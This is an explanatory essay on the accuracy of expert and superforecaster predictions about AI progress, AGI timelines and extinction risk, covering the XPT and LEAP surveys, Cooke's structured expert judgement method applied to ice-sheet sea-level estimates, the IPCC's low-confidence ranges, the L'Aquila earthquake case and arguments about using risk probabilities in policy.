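The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but couldn't wait until 2100 to pay prizes for forecasts about that year. For near-term questions, they rewarded people whose probabilities proved accurate. For distant ones, they asked participants to predict what other participants would say and rewarded those who came closest. This was meant to make participants think hard about the question, since they had to guess what a well-informed group would conclude. The organisers also gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

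The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction here included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. If each group had given the other's forecast the same weight as its own, both would have arrived at about 1.1% using the geometric mean of the odds, or 1.7% using a plain average.

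Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants were calmly weighing evidence, but less so if people seek support for their existing views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

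This could be stubbornness, but it might also be reasonable. A superforecaster may have found the experts' arguments clever and still thought that clever arguments for disaster are usually wrong. An expert may have thought the superforecasters hadn't understood the arguments at all. Elga's problem applies here too, since the two sides disagreed about the things they would have used to judge whom to trust.

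### What happened to the near-term forecasts

By 2025, some of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, covers 38 of the 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The total of 172 presumably counts a question once for each date it asked about. The institute looked at how much probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred.

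| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | AI experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

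Both groups did badly. If their probabilities are treated as four yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58. Answering 50% every time would have earned a much better score of 0.25. An Olympiad gold came in July 2025, but in 2022 the experts had expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

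All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a forecaster who underestimated it would have been wrong on every row. The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better. Because the results share a cause, the fair ratio may be closer to 3.

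The experts' advantage also disappears when one looks beyond AI to all the resolved questions, on which superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The least and most accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The climate questions show how the experts could do better on AI without being better overall. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their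 forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate experts were different people, so this may be a coincidence, but people who choose to work on a technology may well tend to expect a lot of it.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock found much the same in 2005. The questions favored these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

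### Whether accurate forecasters fear AI less

The most accurate participants did not agree about the long run, so their accuracy doesn't give a reader a good reason to favor one long-run view over another. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent difference between the quarters in their views on risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero.

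People on both sides of the argument could misuse this. It shows only that skilled short-run forecasters hold a wide range of views about the long run. It doesn't show that their skill is useless for long-run questions, because nobody knows yet who was right about those.

Even that finding is fairly weak, since 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose that true skill has a correlation of 0.3 with lower estimates of AI risk, but that only a fifth of the variation in people's scores reflects skill and the rest is luck. The correlation that researchers could expect to see is

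$$0.3 \times \sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.13$$

With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15 either way, so a real link of this size could easily have gone unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events.

### A panel that answers again and again

The XPT's participants stopped updating their forecasts when it ended. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), described in *Introducing LEAP*, to follow opinion as it changes. The panel answers new questions regularly for three years. Its experts include computer scientists and people in the AI industry, as well as 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

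Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, split the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each expert} + \text{variance between experts}$$

The differences between the experts' best guesses made up roughly half the variance, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest, so a chart of only the best guesses leaves out about half. If the best guesses have a standard deviation of ten years, and each expert is also unsure by about ten years, the full standard deviation is about 14 years.

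The panel questions the same people repeatedly, so its results also show who has changed their mind. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 8 is a "technology of the century" like electricity and 9 is comparable to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which is reassuring because they had underestimated AI in the earlier tournament.

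### Why 2050 is not the panel's median

In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it did, and the median answer was 2050. The institute's heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without stating that condition, and readers could easily mistake this for a 50% chance by 2050.

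The 50% applies only to futures in which AGI arrives this century. The chance of AGI by 2050 is

$$0.80 \times 0.50 = 0.40$$

The experts also gave years for 25% and 75%, which need the same correction.

| By | If the panel recognises AGI before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the date at about 2057. The superforecasters also said 80%, and their conditional median was 2047, so they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance by then.

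These figures are approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Of three hypothetical experts, Ana gives AGI a 95% chance this century and, if it comes, a 30% chance of coming by 2050. Ben says 80% and 90%, and Chloe says 40% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 28.5%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 28.5%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

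Even so, opinion seems to have moved a long way since 2022. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 46%. Superforecasters on the newer panel give about twice the 20.5% chance, and by a slightly earlier year, though they are different people and the test for AGI is different.

### Forecasts that were out of date within weeks

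The panel also forecasts results that can be checked soon. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% soon after the survey closed, within weeks of the forecast and about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

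But a reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, so GPT-5.2 solved about three more than forecast. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The institute says the final result will be at least 33% even if later sets prove harder, so one lucky score would count in full. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but by less than "five years early" suggests.

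Something similar happened in the spring, when the institute asked about METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the rise the experts had expected by December appeared in less than three weeks.

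The experts' forecast implied that the length would double about every seven months, which was METR's older and slower rate. But they gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. At that rate, the length would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 if it started from 1.5 hours, or by about March 2027 if it started from the Mythos result. Either the experts expected progress to slow down, or they didn't connect the two questions.

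Forecasters who follow AI closely did better on tests, but not on everything. Epoch AI and two partners scored predictions for the end of 2025 made by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals.

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
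| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to about 72% while people were answering, which made those scores easier to forecast. The revenue forecast was the biggest miss. Its starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the true end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, so it's hard to attribute their underestimate to doubts about AI.

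### The question about slow and rapid progress

The panel's most quoted result came from its first survey, in which the institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI would be a useful assistant that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. With rapid progress, it would write prize-worthy novels, outdo any human programmer and develop new cures for cancer. Experts' average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. Both the institute and Gizmodo reported that experts gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

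But the experts were asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous writer titotal shows why the difference matters. A pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win.

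Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

$$0.23 \times 0.85 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.35$$

She believes the chance of rapid progress is 23%, but her best answer is 35% because the institute planned to score answers by their squared error. Under absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%. Few people would work this out during a long survey. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the 23% averages answers to different questions.

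The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended the question itself. He argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and researchers can't score forecasts without an agreed answer, but they can count the panel's votes. Even if a panellist would call progress rapid whatever happened, Karger would find it useful to know how that person expected everyone else to vote. He added that the report's main findings rested on plenty of other evidence.

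titotal accepts that the rest of the report may be sound, but thinks the institute should have asked for the plain probability first and then added questions that it could score. This seems right. The XPT had already shown that it's possible to ask people both what they think and what they expect others to say, and the difference between the two answers was one of its more interesting results.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers, and panellists had no option for less progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds that fall short of the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true. That is a fair reading of the instructions, but people who see three scenarios may assume that the middle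 one is the sensible guess, and about half the answers chose it.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects to one of the institute's summaries, a February 2026 post about when AI will overtake superforecasters, and argues that it differs greatly from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a financial interest in when AI overtakes them, but its advice to read the full report is still good.

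Other forecasts have since used the scenarios as conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the panel's tenth survey, the median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, because only one scenario can happen. No one can therefore check the difference of more than a million deaths between them, which is what a health ministry would most like to know.

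### The date on Metaculus

Metaculus scores its forecasters on thousands of questions, so its date for AGI comes from people who get regular feedback, though not about AGI. That date has moved more than almost anyone else's. In 2020 it was roughly 50 years away, according to the 80,000 Hours review. By January 2025 the site's forecasters gave a 50% chance of AI passing their four-part test by 2031. In late July 2026 the date was October 2032, according to Metaculus's list of questions.

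In those 18 months AI did better on tests than most people expected, but the date moved later by about as much time as had passed. The forecasters may have been too excited at the start of 2025, or the date may have moved because the question's test for AGI includes a robotics task. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard cites a Metaculus date of mid-2032 for a reliable household robot, only a few months before the date for AGI. If robots are the last obstacle, better scores in mathematics and programming shouldn't move the AGI date much, and that date would be a poor guide to when AI could do office work.

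### Whether later dates for AGI are wrong too

Superforecasters and experts have underestimated AI's test scores several times. AGI may also come sooner than they predict, but how much sooner depends on what they think the obstacles to it are.

Suppose an expert expects to wait $W$ years for AGI, and that a fraction $b$ of this is time for AI to get better at the kind of thing tests measure. The rest is for obstacles that tests miss, such as learning on the job or working reliably for months. If test scores turn out to improve $k$ times as fast as she expected, her new wait should be

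$$W\left(\frac{b}{k} + 1 - b\right)$$

An expert who said 2050 in 2026 expected to wait 24 years. If progress on tests is twice as fast as she thought and the tests measure everything that is needed, her date should move to 2038. It should move to 2044 if they measure half of what is needed, and only to 2049 if they measure a tenth. These dates apply only if AI developers face the obstacles one after another. If they work on all of them at once and the untested ones take longest, her date shouldn't move at all.

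Epoch AI's results suggest that many people with late dates think tests miss a lot. Epoch AI compared forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The earlier group predicted higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did very slightly better, a difference that could easily be chance. Evidently, someone can be right about next year's scores and expect HLMI either soon or much later. But all of these people chose to take part in a survey about AI, and 90% of them expected HLMI by 2040. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about an economist on the panel who expects AGI in 2070 and has never thought much about test scores.

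AI revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, while forecasters expected it to double or triple. This result is harder for people who expect AGI to take a long time to explain away, because a common argument for their view is that AI does well on tests but much less well at work people will pay for. Customers may be paying for help with short tasks, which would leave the obstacles to AGI in place. But sceptics would have counted weak revenue as evidence for their view, so they should count strong revenue at least a little against it.

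An expert who underestimated AI's progress on tests should therefore move her date earlier, unless she can say what she thinks the tests leave out. Anyone who defers to her can ask her that. A superforecaster who relied on the general rule that most things change slowly has a weaker reason to keep his date, because that rule has already failed for AI several times.

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. In one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

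## Structured expert judgement on ice sheets and other hazards

The XPT's organisers learned how accurate their forecasters were only years after collecting the forecasts. Engineers and earth scientists often need answers sooner about things their models can't predict, such as what a volcano will do next. Some of them first test the experts on questions whose answers the testers already know or will soon learn. This is a form of structured elicitation, a formal procedure for getting probabilities from experts.

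The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988, is a well-established version of structured expert judgement. According to Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), it helped guide decisions on the Caribbean island of Montserrat during an eruption that began in 1995, and officials have also used it in public health and aviation safety.

### Testing the experts first

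Each expert answers test questions from her own field as well as the target questions the organisers care about. In an early ice-sheet study, one test question was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost in 2009/2010. For every question, the expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

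Her calibration score measures how well the true answers fit this pattern. If $q$ is the number of test questions, $p_i$ the share of answers expected in each of the four intervals and $s_i$ the share that actually fell there, the score is

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ \ge\ 2q\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

The sum is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The chi-squared distribution $\chi^2_3$ describes roughly how large the right-hand side would get by chance alone. $C$ is therefore the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

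An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores informativeness. If $r_i$ is the share of the whole panel's range of answers that her interval $i$ covers, her score on one question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

An expert's information score, $I$, is higher when her ranges are narrower. The analyst averages $I$ over the test questions and multiplies it by her calibration score, $C$, to get her weight, but gives no weight to anyone whose $C$ is below a cutoff. With a cutoff, an expert can maximise her expected weight in the long run only by saying what she believes. The analyst then uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions for the target questions.

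### A small example

Suppose Eva and Finn belong to a larger panel and answer 20 test questions.

| | True answers below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.974 |
| Finn | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.105 |

On a typical question, the panel's answers run from 0 to 100. Eva gives 30, 50 and 70, so her four intervals cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of that range, and her informativeness is 0.551. Finn gives 45, 50 and 55, and his informativeness is 1.758. If each is as precise on every other question, multiplying calibration by informativeness gives 0.974 × 0.551 = 0.537 for Eva and 0.105 × 1.758 = 0.185 for Finn. If nobody else passes the cutoff, Eva gets 74% of the weight and Finn 26%. If she then gives a disaster a 20% chance and he gives it 2%, the weighted answer is about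 15%, compared with 11% if they counted equally.

Finn's ranges are a quarter as wide as Eva's, but this doesn't make up for missing six true answers when he expected to miss two. If he had missed eight, four on each side, his calibration score would have been 0.006, and a cutoff of 0.01 would have given Eva all the weight.

### Whether the weights improve forecasts

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. Cooke's weights did better in 32 of them, but this test is easy to pass because it used the same questions that set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier comparisons and adds that they judged the method by the same product of scores it uses to set the weights.

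Colson and Cooke dealt with the first problem by setting the weights on 80% of the test questions and checking them on the other 20%, for every possible split. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the score was still the product of calibration and informativeness, so a gain in one could hide a loss in the other. On the held-out questions, the weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. A planner who mainly fears being surprised by the outcome might reasonably prefer equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since experts' calibration scores on a single panel commonly differ by a factor of thousands.

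Other researchers found weaker results. Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest and tested them on the one he had removed. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the comparison to 40.

Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is unfair to their method. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five of each. The two experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and their combined forecast gives tails a 50% chance. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favoured heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The analyst then tests this forecast on the tail she removed. The reverse happens when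 she removes a head. The bias is real, but the example doesn't show how much of the missing advantage it explains.

The method seems to work mainly by finding good experts, so it needs a panel that has some. When the best-calibrated expert scored above 0.05, the weighted forecasts did 1.54 times as well as the equally weighted ones on held-out questions, compared with 1.14 times otherwise. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, a later article by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the experts in these 33 studies were well calibrated, though the questions came from their own fields.

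Analysts often choose the cutoff that gives the best combined score on the test questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts and found that this method gave almost all the weight to one or two of them, whose forecasts on new questions were little or no better than equal weighting. Weighting everyone by score, with no cutoff, reduced the error score by 13 to 19%. The experts were simulated, but the result suggests that analysts could keep much of the benefit without relying almost entirely on one or two people.

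### Twenty-two experts on melting ice

Ice sheets are the largest source of uncertainty about future sea levels. Scientists have only about 25 years of satellite records to test their models against, and they have a poor understanding of some of the ways an ice sheet could collapse. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's method to find out what specialists thought the models might be missing.

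Thirteen experts met in Washington and nine near London in early 2018, each group for two days. They answered 16 test questions and then estimated snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, under 2°C and 5°C of warming. They could discuss the second set of questions but answered in private. The next day they saw the preliminary results and could revise their answers, though few did.

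The team also asked the experts how their estimates were linked. For example, if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeded an expert's 95th percentile, how likely was melting to exceed its own 95th percentile? Extreme losses could share a cause, and allowing for this raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

Bamber and colleagues set aside the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. Of the other 20, eight had calibration scores above the cutoff of 0.01. Two of those eight, who scored 0.52 and 0.40, together received 58% of the weight. Under Cooke's formula, an expert would score 0.40 if two of the 16 true answers fell below his 90% ranges and two fell above them. Those ranges would contain only 75% of the true answers, so with 16 questions an expert can get one of the best scores and still be quite overconfident.

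| Sea-level rise from 2000 to 2100 | Median | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets only, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 3–81 cm |
| Ice sheets only, 5°C | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 7–178 cm |
| All sources, 2°C | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 36–126 cm |
| All sources, 5°C | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 62–238 cm |

The weights made a large difference. In a simpler calculation that ignored both the ice loss already under way and the links between estimates, weighting all 20 experts equally produced a median contribution of 81 cm at 5°C of warming. Cooke's method, with the cutoff that gave the best score, produced 51 cm. The lower figure may not be better, because in an earlier ice-sheet study that Colson and Cooke examined, the weighted forecasts did slightly worse than equally weighted ones on held-out questions.

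Nobody has watched a large ice sheet collapse, so the test questions could cover only related matters, such as glaciers in Iceland. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* notes that experts are hard to check against known data when they are judging something nobody has observed. Three percentiles also give little information about what lies beyond the 95th, and *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* finds that high-end projections for Antarctica vary considerably with how researchers turn experts' answers into a full distribution.

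Bamber's team had run a similar exercise in 2012, and the experts' uncertainty had grown since then, even though models had improved. The researchers call this negative learning, and say it is not unusual for people to become less certain as they discover how complicated a problem is. A field can therefore make progress while the range of its experts' forecasts widens.

### A separate range for low confidence

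Although the science behind these estimates was uncertain, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) included them in its Sixth Assessment Report, separately from its main projections. It based its main "likely" range only on processes that it could project with medium confidence. For two emissions scenarios, it also drew a wider range in lighter shading, which included the expert estimates and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse.

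The IPCC built the second range with a probability box, which keeps the lowest and highest figures from several methods instead of averaging them. Suppose one method gives a 17% chance of more than 1 metre of sea-level rise, and another gives a 17% chance of more than 1.6 metres. The average would be 1.3 metres, but the upper edge of the box is 1.6 metres.

*Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* restates some of the results. With high emissions, the likely rise by 2100 was 0.55 to 0.90 metres, at medium confidence. The upper end was 1.61 metres when the low-confidence processes were included, but part of that difference came from assuming very high emissions. In its later Synthesis Report, the IPCC said it could not rule out the higher figure but had left it out of the likely range because it had low confidence in projections of the processes involved.

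If the IPCC had discarded the expert estimates, readers might have thought that sea level could not rise well over one metre. If it had merged them with the rest, its main range would have depended partly on the judgement of eight people, two of whom had most of the weight. Keeping them separate lets planners see both the main range and the expert estimates. NZ SeaRise's *shared socioeconomic pathways*, for example, gives New Zealand's planners separate sets of medium-confidence and low-confidence projections.

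"Low confidence" describes how well scientists understand the processes, and a poorly understood outcome could still be quite probable. People may mistake the phrase for "unlikely", especially because the IPCC also calls its high-end case a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline".

### What people heard in L'Aquila

In Italy in 2009, an official turned scientists' uncertainty into reassurance. Small tremors had shaken the area around L'Aquila for months, and a local technician was alarming people with predictions of a large earthquake. On 31 March, members of a national commission on major risks met in the city. According to the minutes, one seismologist said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out.

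Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television reporter that the scientific community had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. This was wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so one earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases as much as about 2,800 tremors of magnitude 4. An earthquake of that size struck early on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some of the dead said their families used to spend the night outdoors after strong tremors, but had stayed inside because of the reassurance.

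In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk carelessly and giving people false reassurance. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although many news reports said that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict it. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

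"We can't predict it" and "it's unlikely" were both true, but neither showed residents how much the danger had changed. Suppose the chance of a large earthquake in a given week is normally 1 in 100,000 and a swarm of tremors raises it to 1 in 1,000. A seismologist could honestly call the earthquake unlikely and unpredictable, but someone living in an old stone house might want to know that the risk was a hundred times higher than usual. The seismologists would have done better to give a rough range for the risk, as the IPCC did for sea levels, and to make sure the public heard it from them.

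### Test questions for AGI

Researchers who study AI timelines could easily copy much of this. They could ask experts for percentiles, divide the question into parts, and ask how the parts are linked. For instance, they could ask how likely AI's ability to do research is to grow faster than an expert's 95th percentile if computing power does. They could also publish forecasts based on measured trends separately from low-confidence estimates of when AGI will arrive.

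Weighting the experts would be a bigger change. AI Impacts gives every respondent's forecast equal weight, and the Forecasting Research Institute mostly reports medians. Some AI researchers have used Cooke's method, but to combine answers from AI models rather than people. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) weights several language models by their answers to test questions. It reports that this gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, with the clearest advantage when some models were unreliable. This doesn't show whether the method would work on people forecasting AGI.

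The main obstacle is finding test questions that resemble the target. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) says questions about future events are better than questions about past ones, and it distinguishes questions close to the target from merely adjacent ones. Some studies can use test questions very close to the target. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the organisers tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future ones.

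With AI, the obvious test questions are about next year's benchmark scores, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. Experts can't look up the answers, and the organisers would have them within about a year. But skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. It also had no clear link to long-run views in the XPT, so weighting experts by it might hardly change the combined forecast. Glaciologists' skill at test questions may not carry over to collapsing ice sheets either, but both tasks involve estimating amounts of ice.

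Asking when AI will reach various milestones would be closer to the target, but an analyst who scores the answers before every milestone has arrived can misjudge a well-calibrated expert. Suppose a perfectly calibrated expert gives a median date of the end of 2030 for each of 20 milestones. By then, one should have arrived before her 5th percentile and nine more between her 5th and 50th. If the analyst scores her at the end of 2030 on the ten that have arrived, none will be later than her median. Her calibration score will be 0.003, low enough to exclude her, and the analyst will wrongly conclude that her dates are too late. The analyst could avoid this by asking what AI will be able to do by a fixed date, as Epoch AI did for the end of 2025.

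The outcomes of the test questions would also share causes, as those of the XPT's questions about AI did, so Cooke's formula would count one mistake many times. If most AI experts made the same mistake, perhaps none of them would pass the cutoff. The analyst would then have to lower the cutoff or go back to weighting the experts equally.

A day of test questions would show how often the true answers fall inside AI experts' 90% ranges. More than two thirds of the experts in Cooke's studies failed that kind of test in their own fields. Unless an AI researcher has passed such a test, a listener should assume that the chance of AGI arriving outside the researcher's 90% range is more than 10%.

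## Using expert views in decisions when the date is deeply uncertain

Governments have to decide how to prepare for AGI using forecasts that have passed few tests and differ by decades. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved can't agree on how to model the future or on the probabilities. Some conclude that officials should ignore the forecasts.

### The case against using the numbers

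Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They start from a government's duty to justify its restrictions to its citizens. Someone who offers odds on a horse race needn't explain them, because nobody has to take the bet. But a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly disadvantages everyone who would have used them, so it should be able to give those people reasons, not just a probability.

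Forecasters can't estimate the risk of human extinction from AI by looking at similar past cases, because there are none. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of comparable drivers. The estimate might change by 20% depending on who counts as comparable, but that is close enough to set a premium. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, but we can't learn from these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

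A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists can use the thousands of small impacts they have observed to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. The risk from AI depends on technology and politics, and nobody has a comparable theory of those.

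That leaves personal judgement. A forecaster's good record might be a reason to trust it, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long record couldn't show who is right about rare events.

### A hundred million forecasts

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at one in a million, and the first has the better record on ordinary questions. The first may still be overestimating rare dangers by a factor of 10,000, because ordinary questions hardly test for that error.

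Narayanan and Kapoor make the point with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. F is the better forecaster, and the question is how long it would take to find that out.

They first use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave it 70% scores ln 0.7, or −0.36, and someone who was certain of it scores 0, which is perfect. Let $\varepsilon$ be G's minimum of 0.01. F and G differ on only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of events, and on those events F's expected lead is only about $\varepsilon$. Over all events, F's lead averages about $\varepsilon^2$, or 0.0001. Luck affects the scores far more, with a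 variance of about 0.1 for each forecast. To detect the lead over $N$ forecasts, a tester needs

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \varepsilon^2, \quad\text{so}\quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8$$

Each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the tester could be 95% sure of seeing F ahead. With the Brier score, F's lead is even smaller, and the number rises to about a trillion.

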